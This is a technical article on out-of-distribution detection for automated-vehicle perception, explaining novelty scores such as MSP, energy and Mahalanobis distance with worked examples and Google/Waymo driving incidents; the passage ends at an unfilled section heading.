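# Novelty and Hazard in Flagged Driving Scenes

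## Novelty flags, perception errors and hazards

Automated vehicles recognise the things around them with machine-learned models trained on a finite stock of recorded driving, so they eventually meet something the recordings did not contain. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it is unlike the model's training data, and they build OOD detectors to flag these inputs during the drive or afterwards from the logs. These detectors are at best an indirect way to find danger. Models sometimes fail in unfamiliar scenes, as engineers hope when they use OOD detectors to look for errors, but cars also get through many such scenes without trouble and make many of their mistakes in scenes that look ordinary.

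Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo at the end of 2016, met a clear case of each in Mountain View, California.

By November 2014, one of Google's self-driving cars had encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the street with a broom. Chris Urmson, the project's director, showed the scene in his talk *How a driverless car sees the road* (2015) and said the cars had managed to slow down and drive safely. Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, wrote that the car stopped and would not go farther. WardsAuto reported that John Krafcik, who ran the project by 2016, told a conference that Google had no code for such a case and that the car waited for the road to clear before continuing. These accounts could all describe the same encounter, and in each the car acted cautiously. Urmson and Krafcik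 were both promoting the project, so the scene is evidence that a car can handle something this odd, but not of how often it will.

The second case is a collision with a city bus on El Camino Real on 14 February 2016. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) explains that quite a few of the boulevard's right-hand lanes have room for two lines of traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016) bases its account on the accident report to the state. Google's self-driving Lexus SUV was keeping close to the right-hand kerb, ready to turn into Castro Street, when it met sandbags around a manhole and had to move back towards the centre of the lane to get past them. It let a few cars go by and then pulled left as the bus approached from behind. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) reports that cameras aboard the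 bus recorded the Lexus edging into its path and striking its right side. The damage was slight, but *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) described the collision as apparently the first accident that one of Google's cars had caused.

The sandbags in the scene were mildly odd, but Google's car had detected them and was steering around them when it hit a bus, one of the most common things on a city street. Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus* drew this contrast at the time.

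### What a flag measures

The training data are a sample from the training distribution, which is roughly all the driving that might have turned up in the recordings, given where, when and how the team made them. Nobody can draw the distribution's edge exactly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously inside it. They brightened a set of test photographs in steps and asked at which step the pictures stopped belonging to the distribution. At a brightness factor of two, their network still classified about 80 per cent correctly, against 94 per cent on the originals. There seems to be no principled way to decide whether those pictures are outside the distribution, so somebody has to choose where to put the boundary.

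Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, built a novelty score for a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Their method first marks the pixels that contributed most to the steering output. It then passes this mask through an autoencoder, a small network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on masks of training images, it reconstructs those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the similarity between the mask and its reconstruction, on a scale from −1 to 1, where low similarity means high novelty. New images from real driving in Mountain View averaged about 0.7. Images from an indoor track for model cars scored near zero, and the method classed all of them as novel. Telling a street from an indoor track is an easy test, though. Chen and colleagues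 also state that the score is not meant to establish whether the steering output is right. The network may steer correctly on an image quite unlike its training data.

In the earlier work that Chen and colleagues build on, an image counts as novel when its rebuilding error is above the 99th percentile of errors on the training set, so about one ordinary image in a hundred will be flagged. Urmson estimated that a self-driving car makes about ten decisions a second. A car that scored images at that rate would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Consecutive frames look alike, so the alarms would come in bursts, but the average rate would be the same.

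A flag is a scene that the system picks out for upload or review because its score passed the threshold or another trigger fired, such as a sudden hard brake. A flagged scene can be novel in two ways. In semantic shift, the object belongs to a class the model has no label for. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model whose street-scene training set has no class for dogs, so any label the model returns will be wrong. In covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed, for example because of fog, a low sun or an unusual coat of paint. These terms are not used consistently. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known objects with unusual attributes or in unusual positions, such as an overturned truck, which counts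 as covariate shift here.

### From an unusual input to harm

The car industry's terms for what happens after the input arrives come from ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the driving scenario that initiates the system's reaction. In the standard's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led it to misidentify the sign.

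An unusual input can lead to a perception error (a missed, invented, misplaced or misclassified object), the error to hazardous vehicle behaviour, and that behaviour to harm, but each of these can happen without leading to the next.

A child in a Halloween costume is an unusual input, but the model may well label the child correctly. If the model does make an error, the rest of the system may compensate for it. For example, a camera model might mistake a sign for a car while the radar shows open road, and the vehicle drives on. The ISO standard uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness in one component that leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with weaknesses in others. Hazardous behaviour does not always cause harm either, as when a vehicle brakes hard needlessly on an empty highway. Under the ISO standard, harm also requires that the scenario contain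 conditions in which the hazard can do damage, such as a car close behind, and that the people involved fail to bring the event under control.

The definition does not require a triggering condition to be rare or to look odd. Road signs, for example, can be triggering conditions even though they are common on highways. A scene that merely looks strange is at most a "potential" triggering condition, ISO's term for a condition that nobody has yet shown can initiate a reaction of this sort. Most flags have this status when they first reach a reviewer.

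### Model scope

If novelty is only a stand-in, one would like a name for the thing it stands in for. Guérin and colleagues supply one. Write f for the model and Ω(x) for the true answer on input x. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An ideal monitor would accept every input inside the network's scope and reject every input outside it. An ideal OOD detector would instead do this for the training distribution. The training distribution depends on the task and the data, not on the network, whereas two networks trained on the same data will have somewhat different scopes.

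Some inputs lie outside the training distribution but within the model's scope because the model has generalised to them. A perfect OOD detector rejects these inputs and so discards correct output. Other inputs resemble the training data but lie outside the scope. A perfect OOD detector accepts all of these in-distribution errors, a loss that Guérin and colleagues also measured on standard image datasets. The first kind of mismatch cannot occur under semantic shift, because a model without a label for dogs cannot classify a dog correctly.

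People use novelty mainly because Ω(x) is not available on the road. A team can work out the scope on labelled test data, but a moving car has only the image. The definition also fits a classifier, which gives one answer per picture, better than it fits a car, which has to locate dozens of objects at once and then plan how to respond to them. A car can locate a bus correctly and still wrongly predict whether the bus driver will give way.

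For driving, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the whole vehicle handled the scene. A scene can be novel or familiar, and the vehicle can handle it well or badly, which gives four cases. The two Google scenes are examples of two of them. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017) describes a familiar scene that went well. A car waiting at a stoplight had detected an ambulance approaching from the right, so when the light turned green, it stayed where it was until the ambulance had passed. The example of the remaining case comes from ISO and is a textbook illustration rather than a recorded incident.

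| | Handled | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | A woman in an electric wheelchair chases a duck; the car slows down and waits | A road sign is so uncommon that the specification omits it; the system cannot process it appropriately |
| **Familiar** | An ambulance crosses while the car has a green light; the car stays put | A city bus comes up from behind; the car pulls out into its path |

An OOD detector sorts scenes into the rows of this table, but people concerned with safety want them sorted into the columns. The detector's usefulness depends on what share of the failures fall in the top row.

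A scene's novelty can change as the training data grows. In 2015 Google had children stand around its parked cars to give the sensors and software extra practice, and Fortune (2015) quotes the company as saying that its software allows for unpredictable movement by children, "costumed or not". Once recordings of costumed children enter the training data, the next costumed child is less novel, but the street is no safer or more dangerous than before.

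### Two uses of a flag

A vehicle can act on a flag at once. Ferreira and colleagues survey safety monitors, components that check the output of perception during the drive and start a corrective action when that output appears untrustworthy. A false flag then disrupts the drive needlessly. Urmson said bluntly in his talk that nobody will buy a car that stops at random around town. The harm depends on the response. Google's rule for doubtful cases, which Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) sets out, was to slow down first and gather more information, and slowing slightly on a quiet street does little harm. An abrupt stop on a highway can be dangerous, as the road-sign example shows, because the needless braking is itself the hazardous behaviour.

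Flagged scenes can also be saved for later review. A reviewer looks at the scene days later, and a labeller may annotate it to train the next model. A false flag then endangers nobody, but it uses up storage, upload capacity and people's time. Missing a scene is also less serious than in live monitoring, because a similar one may come along next week, whereas a live monitor has only one chance to catch an error in time to prevent its consequences. The same threshold probably won't suit both uses. A scene that the car handled perfectly can be worth labelling, even if a live warning about it was a nuisance.

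People call a flag benign in three senses. In the first, perception was right, as when the costumed child was labelled "child". In the second, perception was wrong but the driving was unaffected, as when a model labels a parade float in a side street as a truck and the car continues straight on as it would have anyway. In the third, the driving changed but without danger, as in the duck scene, where the car slowed down. Perception may have mislabelled the duck as well, since Waymo says Google's software sorted moving objects into vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

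"Benign flag" here covers all three senses. A flag is benign only if the vehicle did not behave hazardously and, as built, would not have. The second condition covers drives on which a human took over. If a test driver brakes half a second before the car would have hit something, the flag is not benign, even though the recording shows a safe stop. A car that brakes hard for a phantom on an empty road has also behaved hazardously, even if nobody was hurt. The third sense requires the most judgement. A car that stops for a duck and moves off when the road clears has only been delayed by a minute. If it had stayed stopped, as in Johnson's version, a reviewer would also have to check what was approaching from behind.

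## Why unusual inputs score high and are often handled correctly

A novelty score's formula determines which inputs score high. Most common scores can rise for reasons that don't affect how the car should drive. Several reuse intermediate results from the network that labels objects, so it helps to know roughly how such a network produces a label.

An image classifier works in two stages. Its earlier layers turn the image x into a list of numbers h(x), the features, of which there are often several hundred. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give one number per class, the logit z_k(x) for class k. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

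p(k | x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The class with the highest probability becomes the label. A car's object detector also has to find objects and draw boxes around them, but it can choose each box's label the same way.

Engineers can compute a score from a trained network without retraining it. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) describes such add-on methods as often the least resource-intensive and most practical choice for large models. It divides them into those that use the logits and those that use the network's internal representations.

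### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the winning class:

MSP(x) = max_k p(k | x)

A low MSP counts as high novelty. MSP falls when the model splits probability between two or more classes, so a person pushing a bicycle may well get a low value, although people push bicycles in every city. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed MSP for detecting both misclassified and OOD inputs, and tested it on each task separately. The paper also describes the probability as a misleading measure of confidence when taken on its own. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called MSP a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat.

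Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit drops by five, the probabilities stay the same, even though the evidence for every class has weakened. The energy score keeps this information. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) writes it as

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

Energy is low when at least one logit is large and high when all of them are small, so high energy counts as high novelty. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares two images, one from the distribution on which the classifier was trained and one from a collection of photographed house numbers. Their MSPs are 1.0 and 0.99, which no practical threshold would separate, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. The two scores are linked by

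log MSP(x) = E(x) + max_k z_k(x)

The energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher on familiar inputs, so the two terms largely cancel. In the example, the largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, and adding them to the energies gives a sum close to zero in both cases.

*TriScore* (2026) points out that energy has its own bias, because some classes get systematically larger logits on ordinary data, regardless of the evidence in a particular image. If a network's logits are larger for cars than for cyclists, an ordinary cyclist will start closer to the novelty threshold than an ordinary car. To correct for this, *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

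### Distance between features

A confident softmax output does not guarantee that the input resembles anything in the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, note that it can stay confident for abnormal inputs that lie far from the decision boundary, the dividing line between classes. They therefore measure distance among the features themselves. Their method first averages the features of the training images in each class c to get a centre μ_c. It then computes one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features usually scatter around their centres and how they vary together. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

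D²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, again with house numbers as the OOD images. They set the threshold so that 95 per cent of ordinary photographs passed. MSP then flagged 32 per cent of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis score flagged 55 per cent. Slightly adjusting the input and using a weighted combination of scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96 per cent.

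The matrix Σ⁻¹ is what sets this score apart from ordinary distance. For the distance to a single centre, the formula is equivalent to

D² = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

where y_i is the deviation along the i-th principal direction of the data and λ_i is the usual variance in that direction. A deviation of a given size therefore counts a hundred times as much where the variance is a hundred times smaller. An input scores high if it departs from the training data in some respect in which the training data hardly vary, even if the classifier makes no use of that respect.

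Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, showed that this is mostly what happens, at least on the ten-class photographs. They split the 512 directions of a network's feature space into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. A classifier using only the nine was right 94.1 per cent of the time, the same as one using all 512. A classifier using only the other 503 was right 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

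Detection, by contrast, got most of its signal from the 503 directions, which the classifier hardly used. Kamoi and Kobayashi measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 503 directions alone reached 0.94, as good as the full score, while the top nine reached 0.88.

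Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, applied a similar distance to objects cut out of two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They measured it between logits, only to the class the network had predicted, and used a separate covariance for each class. A threshold on the raw distance is hard to interpret because the distance has no upper limit, so they converted it into a probability. The conversion relies on squared Mahalanobis distances following a chi-square distribution when the underlying values are Gaussian. A threshold of 99 per cent is therefore easy to interpret if the Gaussian assumption holds. Kamoi and Kobayashi doubt that it holds for the final features of a classifier, which tend to spread outwards like spokes.

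### Scores that ignore the classifier

An autoencoder, the compress-and-rebuild network from the previous section, gives a score without any class labels. The usual score is the mean squared error between the image x and its reconstruction y, taken over all K pixels:

MSE(x, y) = (1/K) Σ_k (x[k] − y[k])²

Anything the autoencoder cannot reconstruct raises this score, and every pixel has the same weight. Chen and colleagues therefore expected the method to do poorly on real streets, where details such as the shape of a cloud or the colour of a shop sign should not affect the steering. They also added noise to one copy of a picture and brightened another. The mean squared difference from the original was almost the same for both copies, 91.7 and 90.6. Image networks tend to handle a change in brightness better than noise, so images with similar error scores can carry quite different risks of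 a mistake. The structural similarity measure that Chen and colleagues preferred did separate the two copies, at 0.98 for the brightened one and 0.64 for the noisy one.

Other scores compare whole scenes. Greer and Trivedi (2024), in *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification*, used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into a vector, its embedding, that lies close to the vectors of captions that fit it. Greer and Trivedi measured how far apart two scenes are by the angle between their embeddings a and b:

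d(a, b) = arccos( a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) )

A clustering algorithm groups scenes whose embeddings lie within a chosen angle of one another, and any ungrouped scene counts as novel. In the experiments, this angle was usually between 0.35 and 0.65 radians, or about 20 to 37 degrees.

To test the method, they built sets of 500 street images that had something in common, such as daylight, and added one image without it. The method should have left only the added image ungrouped. On average it left about 14 images ungrouped, or 3 per cent of the set. It did much better when the odd image contained something extra than when it lacked something. When one scene with a pedestrian was added to scenes without any, the method left that image and two others ungrouped. When the odd scene was the one without pedestrians, it left 88 images ungrouped. Greer and Trivedi suggest that this reflects how people describe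 scenes, since a caption mentions what is there and not what is missing. On footage from fixed cameras above a German motorway, the method isolated the odd image every time, whether it showed snow, fog or an accident. However, these are best-case results, because they tuned the angle for each trial, which a fleet operator could not do without already knowing which image was odd.

One of the extra images that such a score picks up was a city street with a large red and white bus marked "Rapid", and another was a highway with a white van carrying a "MAX" logo. Neither gives any obvious reason to drive differently. Others were novel because of rain, condensation or too much light on the camera, and one showed debris in the vehicle's path. The method gives a team no way to tell the bus from the debris, because both fell outside every group.

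### Atypical features and uncertain labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores taken from a classifier do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution, although people use them for that purpose. A feature-based score measures whether the input's features are atypical, and a logit-based score measures whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to give. A network that has only learned to separate its own classes may not have learned anything that distinguishes inputs from other distributions.

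In one demonstration, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled many pictures of dogs as trucks, with as much confidence as it had for real trucks. Another network, trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, gave dogs almost the same features as cats, because nothing in its training required it to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

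To find out how much better formulas could help, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that separates ordinary images from OOD ones. It used features from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The oracle had examples of both kinds of image, whereas a real detector has only ordinary ones. It still could not separate the two cleanly on difficult OOD sets. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible because the features of the images it missed are too similar. This error stayed above 5 per cent even for a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" may be a little strong, since a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate some of the remaining images. But a curved boundary would also be hard to find without OOD examples.

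A second test concerned useful features whose signal is obscured by uninformative ones. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their main directions, using both ordinary and OOD images, and kept the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC. This improved the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. The method is not a practical way to build a detector, because it requires knowing the OOD images beforehand, and the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others. A fleet team looking only for loose animals could in principle keep the features that pick out animals and drop those that react to shop fronts, but a team looking for anything unusual has to keep both, so it will also flag shop fronts.

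Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right and the network's confidence in any one label is low. Logit-based scores barely separated these photographs from OOD images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The networks also had high confidence on many OOD images. When MSP was the score and the threshold was set to pass 95 per cent of ordinary images, about two thirds of OOD images also passed, averaged over 14 models and three OOD sets.

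One popular remedy is to train the network to be unsure about a set of outliers. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. That seems a poor trade-off for a car, which needs to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothes more than it needs to flag the clothes as unusual. The result also depends on the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, for the energy score, the ideal outcome of such training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from those particular outliers.

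All these experiments used collections of photographs rather than driving footage, and the argument is most convincing for objects of a new class. An uncertain label is a poor sign that an input is OOD, but it could still be a fair sign that the label is wrong, which may be useful to a team looking for perception errors.

### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier uses only two features to tell pedestrians from cyclists. The first feature reflects differences between the classes, such as wheels and a seated posture. The second reflects something unrelated to class, such as how colourful a person's clothes are. The two classes are equally common, and in the training data pedestrians scatter around the point (2, 0) and cyclists around (−2, 0). Both classes are Gaussian with unit covariance (variance 1 in each direction and no correlation), so the Mahalanobis distance is the same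 as ordinary distance.

The ratio of the two probability densities determines the label. Its logarithm at the point (x₁, x₂) is

½[(x₁ + 2)² + x₂²] − ½[(x₁ − 2)² + x₂²] = 4x₁

The second feature cancels out. The probability that the person is a pedestrian is therefore

p(pedestrian | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x₁))

Lee and colleagues note that when the classes share a covariance, a softmax classifier can reproduce these probabilities exactly. Using the weights and biases that Kamoi and Kobayashi give for this classifier, the logits here are 2x₁ − 2 for pedestrian and −2x₁ − 2 for cyclist, and we can compute the energy from them.

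| Person | Features | Distance to nearest centre | Probability of "pedestrian" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pedestrian | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.9997 | −2.0 |
| Pedestrian in costume | (2, 6) | 6 | 0.9997 | −2.0 |
| Half-hidden pedestrian | (−0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.9 |

In two dimensions, the share of a class that lies more than d units from its centre is exp(−d²/2), so a threshold that flags one in a hundred ordinary pedestrians is at a distance of about 3. The pedestrian in costume is at a distance of 6, so the detector flags the scene. Fewer than one in 60 million ordinary pedestrians would be that far out. The classifier still labels this person correctly, with exactly the same confidence as for a typical pedestrian.

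The half-hidden pedestrian is only 1.5 units from the centre of the cyclists, perhaps because a parked bicycle covers the legs. About a third of real cyclists are farther out, so the pedestrian's distance score is too low to be flagged. The classifier wrongly labels this person a cyclist, with a probability of 0.88.

MSP and energy both rank the half-hidden pedestrian as the more novel of the two, which is the more useful order here. Whether they would flag the scene depends on the threshold. About 6 per cent of ordinary people in this example get an MSP of 0.88 or lower. A team that can flag only one in a hundred would have to set the threshold near 0.59, and the half-hidden pedestrian would not be flagged.

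The example assumes that the costume changes only the second feature. In a real network, features are complicated functions of all the pixels, so a costume may also change the ones that determine the label. If a child wearing a cardboard bicycle around the waist has features (−1, 6), the distance to the nearest centre is 6.1, almost the same as before, but the classifier now labels the child a cyclist with a probability of 0.98. Because the distances are so similar, the distance score can't be used to distinguish this costume from the harmless one.

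### Why the car often copes

The first reason models often handle unusual inputs correctly, as in the example, is that the inputs are unusual in features that barely affect the decision. In the network that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, 503 of the 512 directions contributed little to the label but a lot to the novelty score. Most of the ways an input can look unusual would therefore not change the label.

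A coarse label may also be enough for the car to respond correctly. A network that splits its probability between "van" and "truck" in front of a mobile library has a low MSP, but the car can keep its distance from either. Coarser classes would also remove much of the apparent novelty. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that has learned how common each breed is will typically rate any dog as a hundred times more novel than any cat, simply because each breed of dog is rarer. Breeds are too fine a level of detail for someone who only wants to find things that are neither dogs nor cats. Vehicle makes and body types could cause the same problem in driving scenes.

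Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast objects approach or recede. These sensors can detect an obstacle two metres wide and twenty metres ahead even if the camera network can't classify it. The planner may still need the classification to predict what the obstacle will do next, so lidar and radar help most with objects that stay still or keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction.

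The remaining reason is training augmentation. Engineers make altered copies of their training images, such as brighter, darker or shifted ones, and keep the labels unchanged, so the network learns to give the same answer for all of them. This is one way to extend a network's scope beyond its recordings, as in the brightened photographs of Guérin and colleagues. Li and colleagues point out that it also makes the network's own output poor at detecting the same changes, because the training was meant to keep that output steady. A score based on pixels will still react to them, so it flags scenes that the network handles well.

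These reasons apply to different inputs, and each has a limit.

#### Costumes

A pedestrian's costume mostly changes colour and texture. If the outline, gait and size are still those of a person, the features that distinguish pedestrians from everything else may hardly change. Lidar still returns a person-sized shape at the right distance.

This stops working when the costume changes the person's outline. A child inside a large cardboard box has no visible arms or legs, and the network may label the box as a stationary object. Lidar would still prevent the car from driving into it, but a car that predicts the box will stay still may pass closer or faster than it would pass a child. A coarse label does not help here, because passing safely depends on distinguishing a person from an object.

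#### Odd vehicles

Vehicles seem to be the easiest case. The "Rapid" bus and the "MAX" van were flagged for their paintwork or lettering, and "vehicle" is a good enough label for both. The car mainly needs such a vehicle's position, size and motion, and lidar and radar help measure all three.

A correct label can still cause problems when the system's assumptions about that type of object don't hold. A truck with pipes sticking out behind is still a truck, but a bounding box of the usual length won't cover the pipes. Lidar may not correct the mistake, because thin objects return few laser pulses. The system may also correctly label an overturned truck but wrongly predict that it will drive off when the light turns green.

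A coarse label can also be applied to something outside its category. Nitsch and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on road users that labels a deer as a car with high confidence. The self-driving car would brake for either one in its lane. The error is more worrying when the deer is at the roadside, because a planner that treats it as a parked car has no basis for predicting that it might jump out.

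#### Graffiti

Graffiti on a wall, a shutter or the side of a van should not change how the car drives. It is the same sort of detail as the shop signs that Chen and colleagues did not want to affect their score, and lidar measures the same flat surface with or without it.

Graffiti on a traffic sign can matter a great deal, because paint gives most signs their meaning and the graffiti disturbs the features the decision uses. The label "traffic sign" is too coarse to act on, and measuring shape does not help distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80, since both signs have the same shape. A stop sign is easier to recognize because its octagonal outline remains visible. Training on changes of brightness does not prepare a network for a digit that someone has painted over, though a map with stored speed limits might supply the missing number.

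Pixel-based novelty scores are likely to rank these two cases the wrong way round. Chen and colleagues used images of 60 by 160 pixels, or 9,600 in all. A sign of 10 by 10 pixels takes up about 1 per cent of such an image, while a mural might fill a third of it. If the autoencoder reconstructs both equally badly, the mural adds 32 times as much to the mean squared error as the sign does, so any threshold high enough to let the mural pass will also let the sign pass.

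#### Low sun

Low sun changes the brightness, colours and shadows of a whole scene, so it can raise a pixel-based score over most of the image. Data augmentation covers much of this change, and ordinary morning and evening recordings cover more of it. Lidar and radar emit their own light or radio waves, so they can still measure distance.

Augmentation can teach a network to interpret bright images, but not to recover detail lost when glare saturates the camera. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, more light doesn't change it, so the image doesn't show what was in that part of the scene. Greer and Trivedi had not planted the light-saturated frames that their method flagged, and they counted such finds as unexpected successes because the flags gave information about the state of the sensor.

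The worst case is probably a traffic light with the sun directly behind it. Lidar and radar can locate the housing but do not measure the colour of the lamp, which the car needs to decide whether to stop. The car has to treat the signal as unknown unless it can get the colour from another camera or infer it from the surrounding traffic.

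## Why familiar-looking scenes cause errors

Models make many mistakes on data that closely resemble their training data. Benchmarks measure this directly, because developers test a model on pictures from the same collection as its training pictures. Ferreira and colleagues cite the leading ImageNet classifier, which got about 91 per cent of labels right, and the leading model on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, whose marked regions overlapped the true ones by 84.5 per cent on average. Some of these errors don't matter, since many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label and a slightly ragged outline around a car is harmless. Even so, Ferreira and colleagues list in-distribution errors as a separate threat that a safety monitor has to handle.

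Whether a monitor can catch such an error depends largely on what caused it.

### Ambiguous sensor data

The half-hidden pedestrian in the two-feature example got the wrong label because the visible features pointed to a cyclist. In cases like this, the image may not contain enough information for any network to be sure. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input x truly ambiguous if

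P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c

Here P is the real probability that an input like x belongs to class c, whereas a softmax probability is the network's estimate of it. An input is ambiguous only if even a perfectly trained expert could not settle the answer, so a network can be uncertain about an input that is not ambiguous.

More training data does not help with ambiguous inputs. Weiss and Tonella (2022) give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4 in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*. They say the only practical remedy is an input with more information in it. Waymo distinguishes such hard objects from rare ones, for which the model lacks training examples. A car can sometimes get the extra information from another sensor, or by slowing down until the view improves.

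Lidar data quickly become ambiguous with distance. Suppose a lidar sends pulses 0.2 degrees apart, both horizontally and vertically. At 20 metres, neighbouring pulses land about 7 centimetres apart, so a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall reflects about 170 of them. At 100 metres, the gap is 35 centimetres and the same person reflects about seven. Seven points in a narrow column could also be a signpost. Distant people and signposts appear in almost every recorded drive, so a scene like this will probably get a low novelty score.

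Occlusion can remove all data about a hazard. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described the collision in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time. NHTSA had not found that the system erred. Until the child came out, the camera images would have looked much the same with nobody behind the SUV. The reasons for caution were in the surroundings, which included other children and a crossing guard.

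### Which monitors catch ambiguity

Weiss and colleagues wanted to test monitors on ambiguous inputs, but ordinary test sets contain few. From a set of 10,000 handwritten digits, they examined the 300 images a classifier was least certain about and judged only 18 potentially ambiguous. Some of the others were not valid digits, and some were clear digits that the classifier was still unsure about.

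They therefore built a generator that blends two classes into one picture, such as a shape that could be a 3 or an 8, and did the same with small pictures of clothing. The blends mostly worked as intended. A classifier's first guess was right about half the time, but its first two guesses almost always included the right label.

Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 monitors on four network designs, training each network five times. They also added blends to the training data so that the ambiguous test images would be in-distribution. The table shows how well three of the monitors told problem images from ordinary ones, measured by AUROC. In the last two columns, the problem images come from the other dataset.

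| Monitor | Ambiguous digits | Ambiguous clothes | Clothes shown to digit network | Digits shown to clothes network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

MSP and most other scores based on softmax caught the ambiguous pictures, but the scores that measure novelty did not. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.31, which means it ranked the ambiguous picture as less novel than the ordinary one in about seven pairs out of ten. A team that reviewed the pictures with the highest distances first would tend to reach the ambiguous ones last. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several different monitors to cover all these inputs.

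The set-up somewhat favoured this result. The networks had trained on blends, so they could learn to split their probability between two classes, and blends were likely to get low novelty scores. In a driving dataset, an annotator may give a half-hidden figure a single label, so the network may not learn to be unsure about it. The pictures are also small and grey, and objects that are half shoe and half handbag don't occur in real scenes. I still expect novelty scores to miss much of the ambiguity in driving data, because distant and half-hidden objects are so common.

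A more serious limitation for cars is that the monitors that worked well all need a softmax output. Weiss and colleagues point out that these monitors therefore cannot be used with networks that output a continuous value, such as a steering angle.

### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, the network gives a new kind of object nearly the same features as a class it was trained on, even if the object looks strange to a person. Suppose x is a car, x′ is a deer, and their features are identical, so h(x′) = h(x). The logits, MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance are then the same for both, because they are all functions of h, and no other function of h can separate the deer from the car.

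For example, one network gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The same problem may occur when a network that classifies road users labels a deer as a car.

Weiss and colleagues think feature collapse is the likely reason softmax-based monitors did poorly on images from the other dataset. If so, the collapse was only partial, because the Mahalanobis distance uses activations from the same networks and still reached 0.95 or more. Some difference must have remained in the activations, even though it had little effect on the output.

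An autoencoder avoids this problem because it does not use the classifier's features, but it can fail in another way. The one trained on clothes detected digits no better than chance, apparently because digits are simpler and it could reconstruct them too.

### Spurious cues

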